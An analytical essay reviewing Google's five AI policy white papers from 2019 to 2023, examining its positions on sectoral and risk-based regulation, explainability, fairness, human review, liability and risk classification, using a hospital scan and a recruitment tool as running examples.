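# Google's AI policy white papers, 2019 to 2023

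## What Google published and why

Between January 2019 and November 2023, Google published five white papers on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The papers set out the company's policy positions, mainly for lawmakers and regulators. When the first came out, most people encountered AI in tools such as photo search and spam filters. By the time of the last, the public was arguing about chatbots, the European Union was finishing a law on AI, and Google had widened its advice to cover what governments should fund as well as what they should restrict.

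### The AI Principles and the 2019 paper

The series followed a dispute inside Google. In 2018 staff protested against a Pentagon contract to interpret drone footage, and Google gave up the contract, according to ETCentric's *Google's AI White Paper Calls for Self-Regulation, Not Laws*. That June Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI Principles (on 7 June, according to the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency). Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) lists seven principles, which cover social benefit, bias, safety, accountability, privacy, scientific standards and how Google will let others use its tools. Google also listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and still referred to that list in *Responsible AI*, its review of 2022.

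Google's AI Principles were a response to its employees' concerns, not to those of governments, which had no say in them. By the winter of 2018, politicians such as French President Emmanuel Macron were talking about regulating some uses of AI and banning others.

Google published *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* ("the 2019 paper") in January 2019. In its 30 numbered pages, Google asked governments and civil society groups worldwide for guidance in five areas (explainability, fairness, safety, the division of work between people and machines, and liability), but said that existing law and industry's own rules would be enough "in the vast majority of instances". Google gave an example in the post announcing the paper, *Engaging policy stakeholders on issues in AI governance*: medical device regulations should continue to govern medical devices, whether or not the devices contain AI.

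### 2020, and a paper without a date

In January 2020 Pichai visited Brussels to talk about AI, as Google mentions in *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*. That year the company adopted a line of his that it has repeated ever since, that AI is too important not to regulate and the only question is how. This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because Google also held that most of that regulation already existed.

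Governments had begun to ask for comments on draft AI policies. Google's *Policy perspectives* page lists eleven filings from November 2019 to January 2022, written for officials in Washington, Brussels and New Delhi. Google responded to the White House budget office's draft guidance on AI in March 2020 and to the European Commission's first plan for AI rules in May.

Google's *Building a responsible regulatory framework for AI* (2020, dated from its file name) seems to set out the position those filings share. Google wrote the six-page paper to persuade policymakers anywhere to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields, in proportion to the risk.

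The third paper, Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, is undated and has 18 pages and twelve numbered recommendations. Google wrote it to help regulators turn principles into working requirements, so it discusses risk assessments, disclosure and audits, while the 2020 framework paper stays general.

Some of the evidence for its date is in the text itself. Google quotes Pichai's line, cites work on neural networks that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published in 2020, and describes the Global Partnership on AI, which governments launched in June 2020, as "emerging". The text is therefore very unlikely to date from before mid-2020. It doesn't mention chatbots or the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. A guide for regulators written much after that would probably have covered the Act.

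Evidence from outside the paper suggests a later date. Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools to AI developers, treated the paper as a new release in a blog post dated 17 April, *Googles New AI Regulation Recommendations*. The post gives no year, but it mentions that Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak had "recently" signed the open letter for a six-month pause in AI development, which came out in March 2023. Neither the 2022 progress update nor Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) mentions the Recommendations in its section on policy. In spring 2023, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, listed five principles for AI policy in a post titled *A shared agenda for responsible AI progress*. They match the first five recommendations in order and nearly in wording.

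Google most likely drafted most of the Recommendations in 2020 or 2021 and released them in early 2023. The blog post is weak evidence for the release date, and Google may have released them earlier without announcing it. Either way, the Recommendations come after the 2020 framework paper and before the two later papers, and their contents date from the period before chatbots.

### The papers of 2023

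OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months Google was opening its own chatbot, Bard, to a growing number of users. After the pause letter, Walker (2023) argued in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* that calls for a halt were unlikely to succeed and risked forgoing AI's benefits. Google published that post on 19 May with "A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence" (the Policy Agenda), which groups its requests to governments under opportunity, responsibility and security. The security heading was new, and export controls and cyberattacks had played little part in the earlier papers. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and Google was still submitting comments on it.

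Over the next six months, the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers, the United Nations set up an advisory body, and, at the end of October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In an opinion article for The Hill, Walker (2023) welcomed the G7 code as a "strong and consistent framework". On 14 November Google published the *AI Opportunity Agenda* (the Opportunity Agenda), which builds on the Policy Agenda and is also for policymakers. In *An opportunity agenda for AI*, Walker (2023) cited all three developments and said it was time to "widen the aperture". He told Fox Business that responsibility and opportunity were "two sides of the same coin". Google now wanted governments to invest in computing infrastructure, train workers and adopt AI in public services.

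Google has continued to publish AI policy papers. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a new industry-funded body under federal oversight for the most advanced models.

### The terms, in one hospital

Much of the argument depends on a few terms, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a hospital buys software that marks suspected tumours on patients' scans. A medical-software firm built the product on a general image-recognition model that it rents from a cloud company.

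Under **sectoral regulation**, each field's regulator makes and enforces the rules for AI used in that field. The medical device regulator would decide whether the scan software is fit for sale, and a banking regulator would oversee AI that scores loan applications. **Horizontal regulation** is a single law covering AI in all fields, so the hospital's software and the bank's would both fall under it.

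**Risk-based regulation** imposes duties that grow with the likelihood and severity of harm from a given use. Google pointed out in its 2020 framework paper that the same vision technology can look for tumours in medical scans and sort holiday photos. A missed tumour can kill someone, unlike a misfiled photo, so a risk-based rule would demand a lot of the scan software and perhaps nothing of the photo app. Google asks for risk-based regulation and argues against "horizontal" regulation, meaning a single law for all fields, but a law can be both. The EU's AI Act, for example, is a single law that sorts uses by risk.

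**Self-regulation** means rules that companies set for themselves, such as Google's AI Principles, or a promise by the medical-software firm to test each new version on scans from several hospitals. **Co-regulation** means rules that companies and government set or enforce together. An industry committee might write a testing standard, and the medical regulator might accept a pass as evidence of safety. Google usually groups the two as "self- and co-regulatory approaches", which obscures a difference that matters to the patient, because only co-regulation includes a public authority that can refuse to approve the software.

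The last two terms are **developer**, which means an organisation that builds an AI system or a component of one, and **deployer**, which means one that puts it to use. The cloud company and the medical-software firm are both developers here, and the hospital is the deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) instead reserves "developer" for the organisation that trains the model and uses "deployer" for the one that adapts it to a purpose, which would make the medical-software firm the deployer and the hospital a user. The AI Act uses "provider" instead of "developer". Its definition, reproduced in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), covers anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The medical-software firm is clearly a provider under that definition. The labels differ because the medical-software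 firm builds on one company's work and sells to another, and any rule about duties has to settle which ones apply to such a firm.

### What a company's white paper is evidence of

A white paper is good evidence of the policies a company wanted governments to believe it supported when the paper was published. Google's five papers are not binding, so it could drop any position in them without breaking a promise, and regulators don't have to respond to them.

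The papers are much weaker as evidence about the world. In the 2019 paper, Google wrote that self- and co-regulation had so far been "largely successful at curbing inopportune AI use", but it cited no study, so a reader cannot tell from the paper whether this is true. Statements about Google's own conduct are easier to check, such as its claim that it had chosen not to offer a general facial recognition service to outside programmers. Concessions also deserve some extra weight. In the same paper, Google granted that leaving the most contentious uses of AI to companies would be "undemocratic", though its commercial interest did not call for saying so.

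That interest is large because Google sells image-recognition services through its cloud business, so it could be the maker of the model in the hospital case. A rule that covers the model's maker could cost Google much more than one that puts the paperwork on the hospital. Weights & Biases raised the general worry about a conflict of interest in 2023 under the heading "Player Playing Referee?", though it liked most of the recommendations.

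Google does not necessarily want as little regulation as possible. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out that large companies bear the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones, so strict rules can protect a firm that is already dominant. The same paper reports that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to regulate the downstream firms that build on general-purpose models rather than the makers of the models. If both points are right, a company's interests are a better guide to which firms it will want regulated than to how much regulation it will accept.

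A company that recommends rules also helps to define what counts as an AI problem, as Tech Policy Press pointed out in a commentary on Google's 2026 proposals. So the five papers are worth reading for what they leave out as well as what they propose.

### Where Google and its critics part

How much new law does AI need? Google's answer in the hospital case is that the medical device rules already apply, and that lawmakers should add to them only where someone can show a gap. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, objected that too much reliance on industry's self-regulation fails to hold the makers and users of AI to what the public, through its democratic institutions, demands of them. (Jack Clark works at Anthropic, a rival of Google's, so this criticism has an interested party behind it as well.)

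In June 2023 Google advised the US government to spread the oversight of AI across existing agencies rather than create a single AI regulator, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023), which cites the Washington Post. The Policy Agenda, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, likewise recommends that governments direct sectoral regulators to update their oversight to cover AI. This assumes that a medical regulator, for example, knows enough, or can soon learn enough, to judge a neural network. Hadfield and Clark think that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised technical knowledge, and propose that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators.

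The remaining dispute is over who in the supply chain should carry the duties. The German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, replied to the 2019 paper with *AI Tool Builders and Their Users*, which asks who is responsible when the tools fail. In the Recommendations, Google gave most of the duties to the deployer, arguing that only the deployer knows what the system is for. The hospital does know that, but it may not know that the image model does badly on scans from older machines, even if the cloud company found this out in testing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* concludes from such gaps in knowledge that no one party should carry all the duties, because that party would be responsible for things outside its knowledge and control.

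## The 2019 case for guidance within existing law

In its 2019 paper, Google argued for guidance within existing law because much of that law already applied to AI. It cited medical device rules, product liability and negligence law, which cover AI inside a physical product or service, and human rights law, which covers privacy and equal treatment. Google expected these rules, together with self-regulation and co-regulation, to be enough in nearly all cases. In the rare exceptions, it thought experts in industry and academia were mostly well placed to spot and reduce the risk, in consultation with government and civil society.

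Relying on existing law leaves governments to clarify what they expect. Negligence law, for example, requires reasonable care, but in 2019 few developers could have said how much testing of a neural network counts as reasonable. Google asked for such guidance on explanations, fairness, safety, human oversight and liability, but was wary of governments going further. Charina Chou, who co-wrote the paper, told Wired that it was "not necessarily super obvious what things should be regulated and what shouldn't", according to Biometric Update's *White paper lays out Google position on government involvement in AI*.

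Google included a short history of how societies handled five earlier technologies, but it supports the thesis less than one might expect. Only the genetic engineering example is mainly about self-restraint, with researchers agreeing to voluntary limits at a meeting at Asilomar. In the other cases, governments barred research on human embryos older than 14 days, signed treaties on nuclear weapons and outer space, and banned PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, though the American ban came about fifty years after production began. Google did say that no earlier technology is directly comparable to AI, which is fair, but it also means the history can't be used to support self-regulation.

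### Explanations

Google argued that the explanation a person gets should depend on who is asking, how much is at stake and how easily they can contest the decision. Software that influences a parole hearing needs a far better explanation than software that assigns restaurant tables, because a diner can ask for another table or leave, while a prisoner can't walk away. A patient wants plain language and grounds for an objection, while the expert who certifies the hospital's scan software needs technical detail about its reliability.

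Google also wanted AI systems to be compared with the people who would otherwise decide. An oncologist may struggle to explain a hunch that a cancer has returned, whereas an AI system might at least produce biomarker levels and scans from 100 similar patients. Engineers can usually get some idea of how a complex system works, but Google thought this would rarely be economic at scale, and that unreasonable requirements could block life-saving products. It noted that nobody expects an airline to explain to passengers why a plane takes a particular computer-generated route. An accident investigator would expect an explanation, though, so the analogy only supports explaining less to the public.

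Google suggested a scale of explanation levels as one starting point, which regulators could use to set a minimum for each sector. A photo app might need the lowest level and a parole tool one near the highest. Google didn't draft the scale. It also asked governments and others to collect examples of good and bad explanations, with comments, and to write guidelines for some hypothetical cases.

Google proposed substitutes for cases where an explanation isn't feasible "for technical or commercial reasons". Users could flag outputs that look wrong, and people could appeal to a human reviewer. A "red team" could attack the system to find its weak points. Auditors could check the paperwork, or feed the system a range of inputs and see whether some groups get worse results. Google expected outside bodies to do such audits only "in some select instances".

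These substitutes differ in what they replace. An audit can establish how many tumours the scan software misses, but not why it missed a particular patient's tumour. The exemption for "commercial reasons" is also broad, since explaining a decision nearly always involves some expense.

### Fairness, and a question about loans

Google said that reasonable definitions of fairness conflict, and that a developer has to choose one before building the system. For example, it asked whether it is fairer to lend to two groups at the same rate, even if they repay at different rates, or in proportion to how often each group repays.

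In a hypothetical example of the conflict, groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 80 in A and 60 in B would repay. The lender has 140 loans to give and can rank applicants perfectly, so within each group it lends first to those who would repay.

| | Equal approval rates | In proportion to repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to A and B | 70 and 70 | 80 and 60 |
| Defaults | 10, all in B | 0 |
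| Good applicants refused | 10, all in A | 0 |

The second column looks better on every line, but it means that someone in A is a third more likely to get a loan than someone in B. If B's members repay less often because past discrimination left them poorer, the lender is passing that disadvantage on. Equal rates avoid this at a price. Ten people in A lose loans they would have repaid, and ten in B take on debts they can't pay. Perfect prediction doesn't settle the matter, so better AI won't settle it either. (A real lender would also make mistakes under both rules.)

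Google had already released code for training models to meet either "demographic parity" (here, equal approval rates across groups) or "equal odds" (equal error rates across groups). The 80–60 split meets equal odds because the lender makes no errors in either group. Choosing between the two standards is an ethical decision, and Google asked governments to say which considerations should take priority in common cases like this one. It also wanted public bodies to be clearer about how they make such trade-offs, since they use algorithms in welfare and criminal justice.

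Testing for racial bias was one area where Google thought existing law fell short. A company may need to infer people's race to check whether its system is racially biased, and some privacy and discrimination laws make that difficult. Google urged policymakers to look for such rules and fix the problem, which would mean giving companies more freedom to make these inferences.

### Safety checks and certification

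On safety, Google wanted researchers from industry, government and universities to write standard workflows and documentation for particular uses, as airlines have for maintenance. A company that followed them could show it had taken due care. As an example of good practice, Google described the AI that controls cooling in its data centres. The AI acts only when its confidence is high, a second layer checks each action, the system switches to a neutral state if the AI breaks a safety constraint, and a human can always override it.

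Google also proposed safety marks for AI products, modelled on the CE mark that manufacturers put on electrical goods in Europe. For example, the maker of a smart lock that recognises faces or fingerprints would test it on a representative set of people and could sell it as certified if it met a preset accuracy level. Google wanted companies to do this assessment themselves, except in fields such as medical devices. The sector's regulator could demand the documents and run its own checks later, "upon concerns".

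Self-assessment costs companies little, and it may be enough for a product whose failures are obvious. But the regulator looks only after someone notices a problem. If the lock opens more often for strangers from one ethnic group than for those from others, individual owners are unlikely to find out, and the company that knows the test results has little reason to report the problem. Random inspections would help, but Google didn't propose any.

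Google asked regulators to weigh the harm of not using AI as well as the harm of using it. If software makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, it argued, keeping it out of use until it is nearly perfect does harm. Google accepted that the required standard would vary, and that in some settings AI should have to be much better than people. It also said the right decision may be not to release a product if the danger is severe and nobody has a reliable defence against it.

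### When a person should decide

Google called it a fallacy, in many instances, to assume that a human reviewer will catch a machine's mistakes, and its reasoning is good. A company can rarely afford to have someone check every output, so it sends reviewers only the cases where the system's confidence falls below some threshold. If a hospital's software wrongly labels a scan clear with 99% confidence, no radiologist sees the scan, because the confidence is above the threshold.

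Reviewers who do see a case may also trust the machine too much, especially after it has been right nearly every time for months. Google suggested remedies such as hiding the system's recommendation until the reviewer has reached a view, or paying a bounty for errors found.

Google wanted a person involved in some decisions, however accurate the AI was. It said courts should never delegate a final verdict or the form of punishment to AI, even if the AI could reduce bias. It also wanted people to have a meaningful part in certain life-altering medical decisions. Google was less firm about credit, housing and education, because having people make every such decision would be too slow. It asked regulators to determine, sector by sector, which decisions should involve a person.

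Google's case study was YouTube, which it owns. From July to September 2018, YouTube removed 7.8 million videos. AI systems had first flagged 81% of them (about 6.3 million), and 74% of those had no views. These figures are evidence that the software was fast. They don't measure wrongful removals, so they can't show whether human reviewers caught the software's errors in "context-sensitive tasks", which was the job Google gave them. Most of the removals probably didn't involve such tasks, since YouTube (2018) reported that over 80% of the videos it removed that September were spam or adult content.

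Better evidence began to appear in early 2020, when YouTube first published how often it reverses removals on appeal, as Tubefilter (2020) reported. The pandemic then provided a rough test of what human reviewers contributed. With fewer of them at work, YouTube let software remove more videos without a human check, and removals in the second quarter rose to 11.4 million, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Creators appealed 325,000 removals and got 161,000 videos back, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that the share of successful appeals doubled from 25% to 50%, and that reviewers clear millions of machine-flagged videos every quarter.

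This supports Google's case for keeping people involved much better than the figures Google chose in 2019. But it isn't a clean experiment, because YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy on extremism and child safety that quarter. Creators also appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so nobody outside YouTube can tell how many of the rest were mistakes.

EU law now requires platforms to report the error rates of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) says that between 0.10% and 0.15% of YouTube views went to rule-breaking videos, which again measures what moderation misses. But Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that YouTube did report a precision of 0.8635 on user content for the second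 half of 2025. That would mean about 14 in every 100 videos or other items that the software classed as violations were not. YouTube also reported that its software caught only 0.15% of violations, which is hard to believe because the company credits software with detecting the overwhelming majority of them, so I would not put much weight on either number.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

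Google's starting point on liability was that people and organisations stay responsible for what they do with AI. It thought AI suppliers should warn customers about their products' limits. In the hospital case, the cloud company should disclose that its image model does badly on scans from older machines. Google considered existing contract, product and negligence law largely adequate, and argued against three ways of changing it.

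One proposal was to make AI systems legal persons that victims could sue. Google argued that a human or a company is always liable under existing law, that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine without feelings, that responsibility belongs to humans, and that wrongdoers could hide behind machines they had made. Many opponents of the idea seem to find the last point decisive, since victims could not collect damages from a machine with no money.

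But exempting AI systems from legal fault doesn't guarantee that the blame will fall on a company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. About 36% put some of the fault on the AI system itself. When they learned that it could not bear fault, they often shifted some of that blame to the victim or to the person using the AI. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on the measure.

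Google also opposed strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove that the defendant was at fault. It said that anyone involved in making a system could then be liable for problems they neither knew about nor influenced, and that the risk would discourage innovation. It was particularly worried about liability for "defective information", which it compared to blaming a navigation app for not having information about a flooded road.

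The worry about information is serious, but Google overstated the general case against strict liability. Google explained in an endnote that under the EU's product liability rules of the time, the victim still had to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. A company whose software worked properly would have a good defence. Google said strict liability would increase legal uncertainty, whereas *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that scholars often recommend it for being more predictable and reducing litigation. The same paper argues that developers should carry more of the liability as systems become more autonomous, because the companies operating them can do less to prevent harm.

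### Would joint liability make AI less safe?

Joint liability lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of several responsible parties. Google argued that this could make AI less safe overall, because victims would go after the big companies and smaller ones would have less reason to be careful.

Suppose a missed tumour costs a patient $100,000, and a court finds the medical-software firm 90% at fault and the cloud company 10%. If each pays only its share, the firm owes $90,000 and the cloud company $10,000. Under joint liability, the patient can collect the full $100,000 from the cloud company. If the cloud company can't recover any of the firm's $90,000 share, the firm pays nothing for its carelessness.

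The mechanism is real, and it fits the economics of accident law. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, when several parties can each reduce a risk, a party with no exposure to liability tends to invest too little in reducing it. But Google's conclusion holds only if the small firm can afford to pay and still escapes paying. If the firm is broke, dividing the damages by fault gives it little to fear either, and the patient gets $10,000.

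The cloud company can also protect itself by requiring the firm by contract to repay it, or by insisting on tests before renting out the model. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to be able to share risk through such contracts. A company that expects to pay for its customers' mistakes has a strong reason to supervise them, which could make the whole chain safer.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the simpler case in which the supplier of an AI model becomes liable for accidents. Liability increases safety investment directly but also reduces it by cutting profits, and theory alone can't establish which effect is larger. Under some assumptions, the supplier charges higher fees and nothing else changes.

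Google cited no evidence for its claim, but some exists. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental death rates in the United States fell alongside reforms of joint liability, which is consistent with potential defendants taking more care. In their model, the result depends on whether anyone can observe how careful each party is, and on how the parties' actions combine to cause the harm. Both are hard to judge in an AI supply chain, where no single company has a complete picture, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. I think Google's claim is plausible, but evidence about accidents in general can't establish it for AI.

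Besides any effect on safety, joint liability protects victims when one defendant can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues suggest it for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Colorado's 2026 law, as they describe it, instead holds developers and deployers each responsible for their share of fault in certain discrimination cases. Colorado's approach is closer to what Google wanted, and Google would often be the big company that victims pursue.

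### Google's alternatives on liability

Google wanted governments to change general liability law only after thorough research showed that it was failing. If a field such as health care or aviation needed stricter rules, lawmakers should change that field's rules. A European government that wanted strict liability for AI in medical treatment, for instance, could get it by updating the rules on medical devices.

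Google also suggested safe harbors, which protect companies from liability if they meet set conditions, and caps on damages like those for nuclear plants. Both could encourage useful products that companies would otherwise think too risky, but the victim or the taxpayer bears any loss above a cap. Google was open to compulsory insurance where court cases cost a lot and do little to deter carelessness.

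Google made every option conditional on companies being able to escape liability by showing that they did not proximately cause a "reasonably foreseeable" harm. This takes back much of what Google had just offered on medical AI, because a company that can avoid liability by proving the harm was unforeseeable is not under strict liability in the usual sense.

### The uses Google would not leave to companies

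At the end of the paper, Google said it would be undemocratic to leave some uses of AI to companies, however impartial and responsible. These uses greatly and irrevocably increase the harm that someone could do, and reasonable people disagree about where to draw the line. Google's examples included new kinds of weapons, and technology that stops people from being anonymous in a crowd or trusting what they see.

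Voluntary restraint by companies isn't enough to govern surveillance. Police can use facial recognition to find a missing child or to follow a protester home, and Google's decision not to offer a general facial recognition service didn't bind its competitors. Google accepted that whether and how societies use AI in these ways "rests with government". It promised to share its views on such uses "in the near future", but didn't say who should decide which ones are contentious enough to qualify.

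## The case for rules by sector and by risk, 2020 to 2023

In 2019 Google had mostly asked governments for guidance. By 2020 the European Commission was planning a law, so Google needed a position on what a good AI law would contain. It outlined that position in the 2020 framework paper, added practical details in the Recommendations, and changed parts of it in the two 2023 papers.

### Regulate the use

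Google's basic argument is that AI is a method with many uses, and that governments should regulate the uses. In the Recommendations, Google pointed out that no single law covers all of mathematics or all of biology. The 2020 framework paper adds that people find out what a technique is good for by trying it, so Google feared that early rules on the underlying computer science would block applications nobody had yet thought of.

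Most of the danger depends on the use. Using facial recognition to unlock a phone is much less worrying than using it to watch a crowd, and even within a police force, checking an officer's identity is different from searching for suspects. Google was also wary of treating whole sectors as dangerous. In 2020 the European Commission suggested rules for "high risk sectors" such as healthcare, energy and transport, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Urges EU to Use Current Laws, Not New Ones* (2020). But a police force can use AI in its email system with little risk to anyone, while an online shop can use AI to discriminate between customers. So Google wanted each sector's regulator to judge AI one use at a time.

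The case for sector regulators is that they already know their fields. A medical regulator knows how much harm a missed tumour can do, and has a review process that manufacturers understand. If it adds AI to that process, a company doesn't need a second approval for the same product. Google accepted that some regulators would need more resources, including their own technical experts. Where existing rules didn't obviously cover a high-risk use, it wanted governments to publish "due diligence" criteria that companies could assess themselves against. Google told the European Commission in May 2020 that such cases were "(probably) rare".

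Hiring is hard to regulate by sector. Hospitals, banks and shops all recruit staff, and a banking regulator has no special knowledge of job interviews. The authorities that know about hiring mostly enforce employment and discrimination laws, which apply to every sector. Google was willing to rely on such laws. It noted that in most countries discrimination in lending is illegal whether a loan officer or an algorithm makes the decision, and the same reasoning applies to recruitment. Google was therefore defending existing law more than sectoral law.

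### Compare the machine with what it replaces

Google repeated its 2019 argument that regulators should count the cost of not using AI, which the 2020 framework paper calls looking at "risk-substitution".

Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 people with cancer each year. Its radiologists miss 200 of the tumours, and new software would miss 150. If the regulator keeps the software out for two years because 150 misses sounds unacceptable, the hospital will miss 100 more tumours than it would have with the software. Nobody will blame the regulator for those patients, so there is good reason to require it to count them.

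The answer changes if the delay improves the software. If the developer uses the two years to reduce the misses to 100, and would not have done so without the strict rule, the software detects 50 more tumours a year and makes up for the loss after two years of use. So the argument against the strict rule is strongest where companies would improve their products anyway.

Google's general rule was "parity" between AI and other methods, with exceptions in both directions. Software worse than a human expert might be acceptable for sorting patients in a crisis when doctors are scarce. Self-driving cars might have to be far safer than human drivers, because plenty of people are able and willing to drive. Google also said that better overall accuracy might not be enough if a system did significantly worse than existing methods for some groups.

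Parity is harder to apply to hiring, because few employers know how good their recruiters are. A hospital eventually finds out about many missed tumours, but an employer almost never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. This makes it hard to check a vendor's claim that its software beats human recruiters.

### The brickmaker

In the Recommendations, Google compared a supplier of AI components to a brickmaker, who can't predict every building that will be made from the bricks. The supplier also can't verify what its customers do with the components. Google therefore wanted the deployer to assess the risks and to be "solely responsible" for any legally required disclosure and documentation. The supplier would only have to make sure that its terms of sale didn't prevent the customer from complying.

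There are good reasons for this approach. A system's behaviour depends on how its parts work together, so Google sensibly recommended testing complex systems as a whole. A supplier that had to assess every possible use would have to guess, or else forbid most uses. Google's 2021 comments on European liability law, *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules*, give the example of someone who mistranslates medical advice by using an automatic translation tool not meant for medicine. It would be odd to hold the tool's maker mainly responsible.

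Suppliers can still test their components and tell customers the limits within which those components work. Google agreed that suppliers could provide this information, but it did not want the law to require them to. It had published "model cards", short summaries of performance and known weaknesses, for its own face-detection and object-detection tools.

Google also gave an example that counts against its own argument. When its cloud business developed a tool for recognising celebrities in images and video, it hired the nonprofit BSR to assess the human rights risks, and the results influenced both the tool's design and the policies on its use. Google had therefore assessed, as a supplier, the risks of a component that other companies would use. The example shows that some suppliers can foresee quite a lot of the risks, though it doesn't refute the brickmaker argument, because a celebrity-recognition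 tool has fewer uses than a general vision model.

Deployers may not know things that suppliers know. Google noted that a company building on an open-source model cannot reliably find out what data the model was trained on unless the publisher discloses it. Google meant this as an objection to compulsory disclosure of training data, but it is an equally good objection to making the deployer solely responsible for disclosure.

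The argument had practical consequences for discrimination. In March 2021, Google told Commission officials that users of AI should "bear the obligation not to discriminate", according to minutes that netzpolitik.org obtained and reported in *Google tells EU that users bear responsibility for discrimination*. In recruitment, the user is the employer. A retailer with thousands of applicants could test a screening tool for bias. A firm that hires five people a year would never have enough data to do so, though the tool's vendor might, because it has hundreds of customers.

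### A recruitment tool on the risk grid

To help decide which uses are risky enough for extra duties, Google advised assessors in the Recommendations to rate the severity of a possible harm on a five-step scale from negligible to catastrophic, and its likelihood on another from very unlikely to very likely. Of the 25 possible combinations, Google gave three examples that could count as high-risk, shown in capitals below. If they do, any combination that is at least as severe and at least as likely as one of them should also count.

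| Severity | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | HIGH | high | high | high | high |
| Major | open | open | open | HIGH | high |
| Moderate | open | open | open | open | high |
| Minor | open | open | open | open | HIGH |
| Negligible | open | open | open | open | open |

That settles nine cells and leaves 16 open. Google did not say where high risk begins among those 16, and asked regulators to explain when a use "flips" from low or medium risk to high.

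A retailer might rent software to screen 10,000 job applications a year, 2,000 of them from suitable people. If the software wrongly rejects 1% of the suitable applicants, any one of them is unlikely to be rejected, but the retailer should expect about 20 wrongful rejections a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is roughly two in a billion.

The harm might be minor for someone with three other offers and major for someone who has been out of work for a year. If the retailer assesses the risk to each applicant, the tool falls in an open cell of the grid whether the harm is minor, moderate or major. If it assesses the risk that the tool will harm somebody during the year, the tool is high-risk in all three cases. Google didn't specify which of these risks to assess.

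The retailer would choose the risk category first, since Google assigned the assessment to the deployer, and a high rating would mean more work for the retailer. Regulators could ask to see the documents, or the retailer might file them confidentially with a certification body. The authorities could step in if concerns arose after launch that the retailer had chosen the wrong category, but a rejected applicant who doesn't know how the software ranked anyone else is unlikely to raise such concerns.

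Google's 2023 paper *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence* replaces the grid with a definition. High-risk systems are those "intended" for uses that carry a "material risk" of significantly harming people or property, or of endangering people's access to essential services. A job is not an essential service in the usual sense, so the screening tool is high-risk only if losing a fair chance at a job is a significant harm and the risk is "material". Both are open to argument. The word "intended" also leaves a gap, because a manager might paste job applications into a general chatbot that nobody designed for hiring.

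Interested groups disagreed about how to classify the risk of AI used in recruitment. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, proposed in its *Supporting Document for EU Commission Open Consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) treating systems as riskier when people have little choice about being subject to them, as in recruitment. The recruitment industry's European association, World Employment Confederation-Europe, argued in *Deploying AI EU to find right balance to build trust* that the case for classing all recruitment AI as high-risk was "insufficiently substantiated and specific".

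CDT's test seems the better one for this case, since an applicant can't shop around for an employer's software. The Commission resolved the question by putting tools for screening applications on its list of high-risk uses, as Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* explains. (The AI Act defines risk by probability and severity, as Google's grid does, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.)

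Google saw risks in some recruitment AI. In the March 2021 meeting, it called emotion recognition in job interviews "highly sensitive" and said the practice would need very stringent scrutiny. In June 2026, Google supported "meaningful human oversight in critical employment decisions", which would presumably cover some screening tools.

### What the Policy Agenda would require

If a regulator classed the screening tool as high-risk, the Policy Agenda would require documentation of its intended use, known inappropriate uses and known risks, with advice to deployers on managing those risks. "Independent internal or external experts" would assess the risks. The results would then be disclosed, with protection for trade secrets, though Google didn't specify whether to the regulator, the employer or the public. Documentation and risk management would have to follow the relevant standards as they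 developed.

The phrase about experts is vague. An "internal" expert works for the company under assessment, and Google didn't explain what would make such a person independent. A separate team that reports to the board might qualify, but so might a colleague who works nearby. The Recommendations had been stricter in one respect, since they proposed periodic audits by professionally qualified independent auditors. But those audits would cover a company's procedures, so a vendor with clear goals, proper monitoring and a good complaints process could pass even if its software still rejected too many women.

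Google also wanted penalties to be proportionate to the breach, and it wanted companies to have a reasonable chance to "cure" problems first because the technology was new. A chance to cure is suitable when a vendor forgot to document a known weakness, but it does less for an applicant who lost a job before the vendor fixed the fault.

Governments would also require regulators to publish detailed guidance on how their existing powers apply to AI, and to report regularly on gaps in capacity that make it hard for companies to comply or for regulators to oversee them. Regulators would have to weigh competing aims such as productivity, fairness, privacy and security. The reports would be useful because Google's approach depends on regulators being competent to judge AI, and without the reports a legislature might not find out if regulators lacked that competence.

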